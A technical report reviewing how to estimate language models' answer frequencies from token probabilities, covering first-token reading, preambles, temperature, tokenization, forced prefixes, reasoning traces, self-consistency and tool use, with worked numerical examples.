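Someone who counts replies can find the answer wherever it appears in the text. An evaluator who reads token probabilities has to choose a position to read them at, and the choice can change the result more than a thousandfold. Thelwall and Yang print the log of one reply in which ChatGPT 4o-mini, told to give a score and stop, wrote "Score: 3*" and two line breaks. The reply took five tokens:

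| Position | Token drawn | Probability | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Score" | 0.774 | two asterisks 0.222, "I" 0.002, "Based" 0.0008, "3" 0.0006 |
| 2 | a colon | 1.000 | none above one in a million |
| 3 | a space | 0.998 | a space and two asterisks 0.002 |
| 4 | "3" | 0.997 | "2" 0.003, "4" 0.00005 |
| 5 | an asterisk and two line breaks | 0.999 | an asterisk alone 0.001 |

The probability that a reply opens with "3" is about six in 10,000, and an evaluator who read only the first position would mistake this for how often the model gives a score of 3. Three tokens later, once the reply has begun with "Score: ", the probability that "3" comes next is 0.997.

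Neither is the answer probability. Words that a model writes before its answer, such as "Score:", form a preamble, and the model could have written a different one. If $h$ stands for a preamble (including an empty one), the probability of the answer $a$ to the prompt $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, h)$$

The preamble "Score: " has a probability of 0.774 × 1.000 × 0.998, or 0.772. A 3 follows it with probability 0.997, so the probability of "Score: 3" is 0.770. Replies that open with "3" add 0.0006. Most of the remaining probability belongs to replies that open with two asterisks, which mark bold type. The log doesn't show what score would follow the asterisks, because the service reports probabilities only at each position in the reply it sampled.

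If the bold replies gave a 3 only 90% of the time, the overall chance of some other score would be about 2.5%, roughly eight times the 0.3% at the fourth position. An evaluator who only wants the most likely score could ignore the difference, but it would matter for estimating how often the rarer scores occur.

Averaging the score's probability over several replies solves the problem. The model samples a new preamble for each reply, so about 77% of the readings will come after "Score" and 22% after the asterisks, as the formula requires. Thelwall and Yang find the first score in each reply and rescale the probabilities of the possible scores at that position. Their method is therefore right on average if the service samples at a temperature of 1 without truncation. However, it covers only the replies that contain a score, and a rare reply that began "Based on the provided abstract" reached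 the five-token limit without one.

In the five runs of one article described earlier, the preamble made little difference, because the reply in bold type gave 3* a probability within the range of the plain replies. Across the study, though, Thelwall and Yang noticed that the biggest changes in probability seemed to come when the wording of the reply changed.

### Does the first token match the written answer?

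Many evaluators have read only the probabilities for the first token, because multiple-choice tests seem to call for an immediate letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six chat models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral. For each question, they compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply.

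They used MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, which is built from Pew Research Center surveys. They presented each question ten times with the options in different orders. They also used four prompt formats that varied in strictness. One asked the model to select an option, another asked for only a single letter, a third asked it to start with a single letter, and the fourth gave an example question whose answer was C.

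On OpinionQA, the first-token answer differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for Llama2-7b and 13.3% for Llama2-70b. Some replies opened with a pleasantry, such as "Sure! Based on the information provided in the question", and named an option later. Others named two options or none. Stricter prompts generally reduced the mismatch, but including the example question increased it for five of the six models. With that prompt, the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b, apparently because the example ended in C. The written answers were more evenly spread.

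Refusals caused a large part of the mismatch. Llama2-7b refused to answer just over half of the opinion questions and every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. Comparing the letters' probabilities hides this, because one letter always has the highest probability even if the model would refuse. Suppose a model answers A in 40% of replies, answers B in 10% and refuses in the other half. A then makes up 40% of all replies but 80% of the replies that choose an option, so an evaluator has to say which figure a prediction is for.

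On MMLU, with the prompt that asked for only a single letter, the answers from Llama2-7b's first tokens and its written replies differed in 51.4% of cases. It scored 41.0% by its written replies and 34.9% by its first tokens. For Llama2-70b, the answers differed in 13.2% of cases, and the scores were 55.6% and 53.9%, respectively.

These mismatch rates are only indirect evidence about frequencies, because Wang and colleagues compared the most probable letter with a reply generated by always taking the most probable token. If the first-token probabilities are 51% for A and 49% for B, but sampled replies choose A 49% of the time and B 51%, the result counts as a mismatch even though the predicted frequency is wrong by only two points. If sampled replies instead choose A 95% of the time, the result counts as a match despite an error of 44 points. Mismatches and refusals also became less common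 at higher temperatures, so the published rates apply only to the setting they used.

### What newer models do

Newer models often open with other words too. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked whether the most likely first token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was a letter in 9.5% of questions in MMLU, 2.4% in the science test SciQ and 69.6% in Social IQa, a test of social common sense. For Qwen-2-7B, it was a letter in 85.9% of MMLU questions. So evaluators can't assume that a model that usually starts with a letter on one test will do so on another.

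Llama-3.1-8B still chose the right option on 63.1% of MMLU questions when Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the letters. The ranking of the letters by probability can evidently carry information about the answer even when a reply is unlikely to begin with any of them. But rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 1 in such a case uses a small share of the possible replies to predict how often the model gives each answer.

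Even when a reply starts with an option letter, that letter may not be the answer. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. An evaluator who reads only the first token counts the probability of this reply towards option A. Checking the next token would usually distinguish the article from the option letter.

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared the letter with the highest logprob with human readings of the full reply. Four annotators read 1,000 replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and marked the option that each reply chose. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement, the letter and the annotators agreed at 74.7 when the prompt set no format, and at 94.1 when it required the form "Answer: " and a letter. This test too compares top choices, but it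 suggests that reading letter logprobs is much safer when the replies take the expected form.

An evaluator can check for this without sampling replies by adding up the probabilities of all the options at that position. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* treats a total above about 0.75 as high enough to interpret and sets aside totals such as 0.30. On questions about coloured marbles, GPT-4o put almost all its probability on the options. When GPT-4o-mini had to pick a number from a range, the total was 0.68, so nearly a third of its replies could have begun some other way.

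The opening words of replies from 2026 models can be almost fixed. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied openers such as "First" and "Let" in solutions to school mathematics problems. Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opener an average probability of 99.5%, and Qwen3.6-27B gave its most likely opener 97.4%. We can learn little about the final answer from these probabilities. When Kim and No forced each reply to begin with the model's twentieth most likely opener, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 96.66% to 96.63%, although that opener was about three million times less likely than its most likely one. Qwen's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 90.1%.

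So the choice of preamble may hardly affect how often the model reaches the right answer to a problem that has only one. The models could also work through the problem after the preamble, before answering. The preamble could matter much more for a question about opinions that the model answers immediately afterward.

### Answers of several tokens

Many answers don't fit into a single token. Suppose someone asks a model to name a place worth visiting, and it begins with "New" 60% of the time and "Paris" 40% of the time. After "New", it writes "York" or "Zealand" with equal probability, and every reply ends there. By the chain rule, the probabilities of successive tokens multiply:

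$$P(\text{New York}) = P(\text{New})\,P(\text{York} \mid \text{New}) = 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$$

An evaluator who used the probability of the first token "New" as the probability of the answer "New York" would expect New York in 60% of replies, when the true figure is 30%. The most likely answer is Paris, even though "New" is the most likely first token.

One answer can also have several wordings that start with different tokens, such as "New York", "new york" and "NYC". *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and the fragment "C" 0.131. With minor variants, the tokens that could start the correct answer totalled 0.501. But the most likely token was "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.312.

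At a temperature of 1, about half the replies would begin with one of the correct openings and 31% with "Mos". At a temperature of 0, every reply would begin with "Mos". "Mos" is already ahead at 0.5, where sampling squares the probabilities before rescaling them. The three correct openings then have a combined weight of 0.090, against 0.097 for "Mos". Splitting an answer among several wordings makes its frequency fall faster as the temperature falls.

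Adding up the probabilities of first tokens creates a different problem when two answers start with the same token. Across nine chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, Yeom and colleagues found that in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the right answer. They conclude that these models often had the right answer available. In about four-fifths of these cases, however, the model wrote a token that could begin the right answer and then continued differently, as with "Adam Levine" where the answer was "Adam Smith". The sum counts the full probability of "Adam" toward "Adam Smith", including the part that leads to "Adam Levine", so it can be far above the probability that the model will answer "Adam Smith".

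The same study also looked at answers embedded in full sentences. In 500 replies from Qwen3.5-9B, tokens that could begin the correct answer had almost no probability except where the answer began. There, their probability averaged 0.92 in replies that turned out right and 0.77 in those that turned out wrong. The probability therefore needs to be read where the answer begins, but even there one token can be an unreliable guide to the finished answer, since the average was high in wrong replies too.

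### Why temperature doesn't simply sharpen the whole answer

It is tempting to apply the earlier temperature correction, raising to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling, to the probabilities of whole answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe it as a common misconception that this matches what a temperature setting does, and the place names show why it doesn't. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2:

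| | Paris | New York | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Temperature 0.5, applied at each token | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Whole-answer probabilities, squared and rescaled | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The sampler first chooses between "New" and "Paris". Squaring 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.36 and 0.16, so after normalization "New" rises to 0.69 and "Paris" falls to 0.31. The later choice between "York" and "Zealand" stays even. Lowering the temperature has therefore made Paris, the most likely answer, less common. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability that the model answers Paris also approaches zero.

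The difference lies in when the rescaling happens. As *Power-SMC* (2026) explains, a sampler with a temperature setting rescales the probabilities at every token, whereas sharpening whole answers rescales them once, over all complete sequences. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. In the notation used here, the probability of a reply $y$ at temperature $\tau$ is

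$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})^{1/\tau}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The product of the $Z_t$ depends on the path through the reply. For Paris it is 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52. For New York it is 0.52 × 0.5, or 0.26, because the second choice has its own divisor. The shortcut would work only if every reply had the same product.

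Karan and Du explain that a low temperature favours a token that leads to many moderately likely continuations over one that leads to a single very likely continuation. An evaluator should therefore correct each token's probability before multiplying or adding. Karan and Du also propose a sampler that does sharpen whole sequences, by repeatedly redrawing parts of a reply. The shortcut would be correct for an exact version of that sampler, but it is wrong for the temperature setting of an ordinary service.

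### The space before the letter

Evaluators who read the probabilities of option letters often end the prompt with "Answer:" and look at the next token. They have to decide where to put the space before the letter. Llama 3.1, for example, has separate tokens for "D" with and without a space in front. They can end the prompt at the colon and read the probability of the token that includes the space, or add the space to the prompt and read the probability of the bare letter. Published studies and standard evaluation software use both methods.

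*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 open-weight models. Reading the space and letter as one token gave every model higher accuracy on MMLU, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, the gain for Qwen 2.5 72B was over 11%. The top model on MMLU also changed, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct when the space was in the prompt to Qwen 2.5 72B when it was part of the answer token.

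One likely reason is that the program that splits text into tokens normally joins a space to the letter after it, so a prompt that ends in a separate space is unusual for the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect disappeared with numbered options, because the space before a digit is a separate token whether or not the prompt ends in a space. ChatGPT 4o-mini split "Score: 3*" the same way.

The probabilities changed along with the accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between the probability of the chosen answer and the rate at which it was correct fell from 7.4 points to 1.7. The study did not compare the probabilities under either convention with how often each answer appeared in repeated replies. For predicting those frequencies, the better convention is the one that reproduces the exact tokens before the letter in the repeated queries. Adding the probabilities of "D" with and without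 its space helps only when both can follow the same prompt.

### What each remedy measures

The five-token example from the start of this report can show how the usual remedies differ. In that example, replies could begin with A, B, C, a lower-case "a" or "The". After "The answer is", the model gave B three times the probability it gave A.

| What the evaluator does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
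| Reads the capital letters and rescales | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| Adds lower-case "a" and rescales | 0.687 | 0.223 | 0.090 |
| Restricts the output to A, B and C | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| Forces the reply to begin "The answer is" | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Scores every possible wording in full | 0.607 | 0.319 | 0.074 |
| Samples full replies and classifies them (expected shares) | 0.607 | 0.319 | 0.074 |

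**Adding up variants** corrects how the probabilities are read without changing the model's behaviour. It takes little work, but the second row is further from the answer probabilities than the first. Although including "a" is correct, it makes the rescaled figure worse because the replies that begin with "The" mostly mean B, and rescaling divides their probability as if they favoured A.

**Restricting the output** means blocking every token that does not belong to an option. If each answer is one token, the model then gives each answer as often as its rescaled probability, so it would return A in 65.9% of replies. For longer answers, blocking tokens one at a time can distort the proportions. If only New York and Paris are permitted, the model still starts with "New" 60% of the time and then has to continue with "York". It therefore answers New York 60% of the time and Paris 40%, although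 without the restriction it answers Paris more often than New York.

**Forcing a prefix** means starting the model's reply with words such as "The correct option is:", which the model then continues as if it had written them. Cappelletti and colleagues found that this raised the share of MMLU questions with an option letter as the most likely next token from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4-14B. Even after forcing a prefix, an evaluator has to check how much probability falls on the options.

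In the formula for the answer probability, a forced prefix replaces the sum over all preambles with a single term. In the toy example, using only that term reverses the order of A and B. Kim and No's results with forced openers suggest that real prefixes may distort the estimate much less, but an evaluator can't tell how much a prefix distorts it from the forced reading alone.

**Scoring whole answers** uses the chain rule to multiply the token probabilities in each candidate text, then adds up the results for all wordings of the same answer. This distinguishes "New York" from "New Zealand", and it gives the exact answer probability if the list of wordings is complete, which it never is for open questions. The calculation also has to include the token that ends the reply. Otherwise the probability of "New York" will include longer replies that begin with the same words, such as "New York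 is overrated, so Paris".

**Sampling and classifying full replies** is the only remedy in the table that needs neither token probabilities nor a list of wordings, and it lets the model reply as it normally would. The resulting estimates have sampling error, and the classifier can make mistakes. On the replies in Wang and colleagues' opinion test, searching for a letter followed by a full stop identified the right option 55% of the time, while a small model trained on 1,000 labelled replies was right 99% of the time.

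Even a 1% error rate can matter when the answer of interest is rare. If a classifier mistakes A for B in 1% of the replies that mean A, a model that always answers A will appear to answer B in 1% of its replies. Good classifiers also do best when the reply format is strict. The best one that Molfese and colleagues tested had an agreement score with the annotators of 98.4 on constrained replies and 95.8 on unconstrained ones.

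A strict format makes answers easier to read by changing how the model replies, so the results apply to the model under that format. In Wang and colleagues' tests, stricter instructions generally produced fewer refusals. An evaluator who requires the model to answer with a letter would therefore underestimate how often users receive a refusal. The format can also change accuracy. In Molfese and colleagues' study, average accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU was 59.7% with free replies and 58.0% with a required format, both judged by the same classifier. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the two accuracies were almost equal.

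Cappelletti and colleagues report that forced prefixes sometimes gave higher accuracy than free replies sorted by a classifier, and they count this as an advantage of the prefixes. That is reasonable if the goal is to get the best score from a model, but if the goal is to predict what the model will say without the prefix, a score that is too high is as much an error as one that is too low. The exception is when the classifier misread the free replies.

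### Eight methods compared on surveys

Ahnert and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these remedies, using 32 million simulated survey responses from ten open-weight models. They gave each model descriptions of respondents from four political surveys in the United States and Germany, then obtained answers in eight ways. Three methods read token probabilities at the first token, at the first token with other words blocked, or after the prefix "My answer is". Three others restricted the output to a fixed format, which was either an option alone, reasoning followed by an option, or a percentage for every option. The last two let the model write freely, then had the same model convert its reply into an option or a set of percentages.

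Restricted choice was among the best methods for predicting individual respondents' answers. Written percentages were best overall for matching the distribution of answers within groups. First-token reading did especially badly on the two German election surveys, which had nine and ten options. In the regression estimates, it raised the share of answers on the wrong option by 36 percentage points for the 2017 election and 61 for 2025, compared with restricted choice. With the prefix, these increases fell to 3 and 18 points. On the American vote question, which had three options, first-token reading and restricted choice performed almost equally, and the prefix did slightly better than both.

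Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate surveys, but they judged methods by how well the results matched real people's answers. A method could predict a model's own replies perfectly and still do badly on that test if the model's opinions differ from the public's. The percentages a model writes out could also match the public's answers well without matching how often the model would choose each option.

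Another of their measurements bears more directly on repeated queries. They presented the options as letters or full text, in normal or reversed order, and measured how far a model's answers agreed across the four versions. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.27 when they read the first token, 0.74 with restricted choice and 0.76 when they classified free replies. The models and survey questions were the same, so much of the instability came from reading the first token. An evaluator who uses the first token to predict free replies may be measuring a preference for a letter or position that the free replies hardly show.

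## What if the model reasons before it answers?

Many models now write out their working before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. This working, the reasoning trace, affects the answer in the same way as a preamble such as "Score:", but it can affect it much more. Each query produces a new trace, and by the time the model reaches the answer token, the trace may have left it only one plausible choice. If $z$ stands for a trace, the answer probability is

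$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.99 after 70% of the traces it writes for a question, and 0.02 after the other 30%. The answer probability of A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.699, so A will appear in about 70 of 100 replies. But an evaluator who calculates A's probability from the logprob in a single reply will get either 0.99 or 0.02.

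Something similar happens with real models. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled at least 64 replies to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that reasons in its visible reply. On 139 of the questions, the most common option letter appeared in less than three quarters of the replies. Bahuguna then sampled the model again and recorded the logprobs of the letters. On 69 questions held back for this test, even in replies that disagreed with the most common answer, the logprob of the chosen letter typically exceeded that of the next-best letter by at least 20.4, which means odds of more than 700 million to one. An evaluator who used the logprobs from one such reply would conclude that the model always gives the same letter.

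### Averaging readings over several traces

As with preambles, an evaluator can read the probability of A after each of several sampled traces and average the readings. The expected value of a reading is the sum over traces given above, so the average is unbiased, as a count is. To compare their errors, let $R$ be the reading after a randomly drawn trace, and let $I$ be 1 when the reply is A and 0 otherwise. The law of total variance gives

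$$\mathrm{Var}(I) = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathbb{E}[R(1-R)]$$

The first term comes from differences between traces, and the second from the draw of the answer token after each trace. Averaging readings removes the second term. Since that term cannot be negative, the average of *n* readings is never noisier than a count of *n* replies. (The readings have to be for the temperature and truncation that the service uses.)

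Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellization. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) applies it to training. The method rewards each reasoning trace by the probability that the model gives the correct answer after it, instead of sampling an answer and checking whether it is correct. The paper proves that this makes the training signal less noisy.

How much an evaluator gains depends on how far the traces have settled the answer. The table compares the example above with one in which the traces leave the answer open:

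| | Traces settle the answer | Traces leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A after 70% of traces | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Probability of A after the other 30% | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability of A | 0.699 | 0.699 |
| Standard error from counting 100 replies | 4.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Standard error from averaging 100 readings | 4.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Share of the variance removed | 6% | 97% |

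In the first column, the variance of one count is 0.210, of which 0.198 comes from differences between traces. Averaging readings can remove only the remaining 0.013, so 100 readings give an estimate about as precise as 106 counted replies. With odds as extreme as those Bahuguna found, the gain would be even smaller. In the second column, one reading is about as precise as 35 counted replies.

### Does reasoning make a judge's scores vary less?

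*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B) as judges. The judges compared pairs of chatbot responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench, for which human preferences were known. In one setting, called pointwise scoring, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9. The final score was either the most probable score (the mode) or the average of all the scores, weighted by their token probabilities (the mean).

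The mean score was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases, which covered different models, datasets and ways of judging, with and without reasoning. Ties explain much of the mean's advantage in pointwise scoring. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses without reasoning, both responses had the same most probable score in 17% of the pairs, and the mean still identified the preferred response in 72% of those pairs.

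Asking the judge to explain itself first reduced this advantage, because it narrowed the distribution of scores. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the original nine-point scale. Wang, Zhang and Choi conclude that reasoning "collapses the spread of the judgment distribution".

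However, the study measured the distribution after only one trace per judgement, which the model produced by always taking the most likely token. So 0.039 is the spread of scores after a single trace. Repeated queries at a temperature of 1 would produce different traces, whose average scores could also differ. The variance between those averages would add to the variance after each trace. If the averages had a standard deviation of 0.095, the total standard deviation would be about 0.103, the same as without reasoning. The study did not combine many runs with reasoning, which it lists as a limitation.

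The study's practical advice does not depend on this. An evaluator who can take only one reading gets more information from a judge that hasn't yet reasoned its way to an answer, and the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of the 40 cases that used scores. But the study doesn't establish that a reasoning judge's scores vary less from query to query.

### When is one trace enough?

Tong, He and colleagues (2025), in *G-VEval*, give a condition under which a single trace is enough. They had GPT-4o grade captions of images and videos from 0 to 100, writing out a reason before each score. If $s$ is the score and $r$ the reason, the expected score over repeated queries is

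$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\,\mathbb{E}[s \mid r]\,\big]$$

The inner term is the probability-weighted score after one reason. If this score hardly varies between reasons, the score after any one reason is close to the average over all of them. Tong and colleagues measured this variance as 0.0144 for scores from 0 to 100 and 0.0087 for ratings from 1 to 5, and concluded that one reason per caption was enough.

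The argument is correct, but whether a variance of 0.0144 is close enough to zero depends on the units. The table gives none, but the paper's example scores, such as 0.563 and 0.830, are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the variance is on that scale too, the standard deviation is 0.12, or 12 points out of 100. The score from a single reason would then often differ from the average by more than ten points.

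Tong and colleagues' appendix first states the condition as a small variance of the score *after* a given reason, but the proof correctly uses the variance *between* reasons. The 70/30 example shows why the first version fails. The answer is almost certain after each trace, so the variance within traces is tiny, but a single reading misses the answer probability by 0.29 or 0.68.

Even when every trace leads to the same expected score, the probabilities of the individual scores can differ between traces. Suppose half the traces always lead to a 3, and each of the others leads to a 2 or a 4 with equal probability. The expected score is 3 after every trace. The model would give a 2 in a quarter of its replies, but an evaluator who read the token probabilities after only one trace would estimate 0% or 50%.

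### Self-consistency

Counting replies avoids the difficulty because each reply comes with its own trace. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a technique from reasoning research, called self-consistency, that is based on such counting. The program samples many traces, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. Counting the answers estimates the total probability of each one over all the traces that lead to it, without calculating the probability of any trace.

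The vote shares estimate the answer probabilities, but the vote returns only the most common answer. The result is A whether A wins by 70 to 30 or by 99 to 1. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model gives each answer should therefore keep the shares.

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, compare these shares with estimates based on the probabilities of whole traces. The squared error of a share is $p(1-p)/n$. The second method multiplies the token probabilities in each sampled trace, then adds the products for the distinct traces that end in A. Each trace contributes its exact probability once the model has produced it, so the error can fall exponentially with the number of samples.

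This works only if a manageable number of traces account for most of the probability. Suppose the 0.699 for A is spread evenly over a million traces. A hundred queries would find about 70 of them, and their probabilities would add up to about 0.00005. Zhou, Tan and colleagues recognise that the advantage fades when the probabilities are very small, and their full method discards traces with low probability. The full method matched self-consistency's best accuracy on four benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using 32 to 64 samples per problem instead of 64 to 128.

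That saving applies to finding correct answers. Their error formula compares an answer's estimated probability with 1 if the answer is right and with 0 if it is wrong. Underestimating how often the model gives a wrong answer therefore lowers the measured error, which is useful for choosing an answer but not for predicting how often the model gives each one.

Even for choosing answers, probabilities may add little to a simple count of votes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight open-weight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations improved on a plain majority vote. Weighted and plain votes returned the same answer 98.5% of the time.

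To measure how consistent a model is across many prompts, evaluators need to sample each prompt more than once. One reply per prompt is the best plan for estimating an average score, but it can't measure consistency, because the most common answer in a sample of one always has a share of 100%. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) analyses the chance that a reply differs from the model's more common answer to a yes-or-no prompt, averaged over prompts. It finds that the number of prompts and the number of replies per prompt should both grow with the square root of the total number of queries.

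### Where in the trace does the model settle on an answer?

Researchers can follow the answer probability through a trace by stopping the model partway and letting it finish many times from that point. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define the probability of an answer after the first *k* tokens of a trace as

$$p_k(a) = \sum_{z_{>k}} P(z_{>k} \mid x, z_{1:k})\,P(a \mid x, z)$$

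where $z_{1:k}$ is the part already written and $z_{>k}$ a possible continuation. Before the trace begins, this is simply the answer probability. At the end, it is the reading that an evaluator gets from the logprobs. In the 70/30 example, it starts at 0.699 and finishes at 0.99 or 0.02. It moves up in some traces and down in others, but its average over all traces stays at 0.699 at every point.

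Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimated these probabilities for sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks. They counted a trace as committed from the first point where one answer had at least 80% of the probability and stayed at or above that level until the end. Even among traces by the same model on the same benchmark, the position of this point had a standard deviation of about a third of the trace's length.

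Other studies force the model to answer before it finishes reasoning, by cutting off the trace and adding words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this after every reasoning step, and *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses it to read the probabilities of option letters partway through traces by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Forcing takes far fewer tokens than letting the model finish, but it measures what the model would answer if it stopped there, which can be very different from its answer after it finishes reasoning.

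*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models could rarely give the right answer to school mathematics problems when stopped early in their reasoning, and that their accuracy rose gradually with each step. The paper concludes that the answer is not determined early, which is right in the sense that the models had not yet done the calculation. But if a model solves a problem in 95% of its attempts, the right answer has a probability of 0.95 before the first token, however badly the model would do if forced to answer then.

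In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used both techniques on 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 100 samples at each sentence. The forced answers changed most after sentences that carried out a calculation. When the model could finish its reasoning, the answers changed most after sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. A calculation may supply the answer, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will often make the same calculation anyway.

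On many problems, the model's answer is stable well before its reasoning ends. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) resumed reasoning traces on mathematics problems from 379 points, four times each. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the answer the model had already reached. At 12 of the 379 points, the original trace had gone on to a wrong answer, but the new continuations kept the earlier answer 47.9% of the time. Keeping the earlier answer and changing it were therefore roughly equally likely at those 12 points, and the original trace shows only one of these outcomes.

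The change can also be gradual. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied traces in which a hint had led a model to a wrong option but the trace didn't mention the hint. They copied the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. The model chose the hinted option more often as the copied part got longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) instead looks for single tokens that change the course of the text after them. The follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), reports that the distribution of outcomes mostly changes smoothly along a trace, but changes suddenly at a few points.

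Continuations of one trace all share its opening, so they estimate $p_k$, not the answer probability, and cannot replace fresh queries. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) continues a single trace from each of its intermediate points and collects the answers. If that trace took the wrong approach in its second sentence, nearly all the answers will come from that approach, even if most fresh queries would avoid it.

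### Switching the reasoning off

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) notes that a model's distribution over answers without reasoning differs from its distribution with reasoning, because the probability without reasoning does not include the sum over reasoning traces. Some services return logprobs only when a model answers without reasoning. An evaluator who switched reasoning off to get them would be predicting the model's reasoned answers from a different distribution.

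Althoubi measured the difference in two Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning on the same weights. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. On 500 mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 334 distinct answers with reasoning and 542 without. When it gave two wrong answers to the same problem, they matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. On the multiple-choice tests, where the options were the same in both modes, wrong answers also matched more often with reasoning.

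Unlike Wang, Zhang and Choi, Althoubi sampled a new trace for every reply, so these figures measure what repeated queries return. But they only cover problems with one correct answer, and reasoning may affect opinions or grades differently.

Reasoning can also affect how good the answers are. In Tong and colleagues' tests, dropping the written reason lowered agreement with human caption ratings from 60.4 to 52.4 on one measure. Switching reasoning off to get a readable distribution may therefore make the model's judgments worse.

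The setting that turns a model's reasoning on or off may not work. According to Althoubi, Bahuguna tried this with a hosted model, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it. Comparing the number of output tokens in the two modes is a simple way to check.

### What an evaluator can measure when the reasoning is hidden

An evaluator can still estimate the answer probability when the trace is hidden, because counting requires only the final answers. If the service also returns logprobs for the answer, the evaluator can average the answer's probabilities across traces without seeing the text of the traces. But the evaluator can't resume a hidden trace from the middle to find out where the model settled on its answer. Adding a published summary of the reasoning to a new prompt would not help, since the original answer followed the full trace.

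Hidden reasoning can also distort counts by using up the token limit before the model answers. In Bahuguna's small pilot on a hosted service, Qwen3.5-9B returned no answers with a limit of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and answered 59% of the time with 8,192. Dropping the unfinished replies is safe only if they would have split between the answers in the same way as the finished ones. Suppose that in the 70/30 example every trace leading to A finishes, but half of the others run out of tokens. A would then make up 82% of the answers instead of 70%. The evaluator should report how many replies were unfinished, or raise the limit until almost none are.

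### Tools, search and internal votes

A model that can search the web or run code adds another source of variation. The text before its answer now includes results that the model did not write, so the sum has to run over those as well:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{z,\,o} P(z, o \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z, o)$$

Here $o$ stands for everything the tools return. The model's token probabilities cover its search terms and final answer, but not which pages the search engine will find. Suppose a model answers A whenever the top result is one article and B whenever it is another. The logprob of its answer will be close to zero every time, and how often it answers A will depend entirely on which article the search engine ranks first.

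Tools can also make replies depend on each other, as Gu and colleagues found when models ran code to pick digits. If the search engine returns the same article all week, all 100 queries will give A, and a change in the rankings could switch every answer to B. Spreading queries over several days helps reveal this, and saving the tool results lets an evaluator measure how often the answer changed when the results did not.

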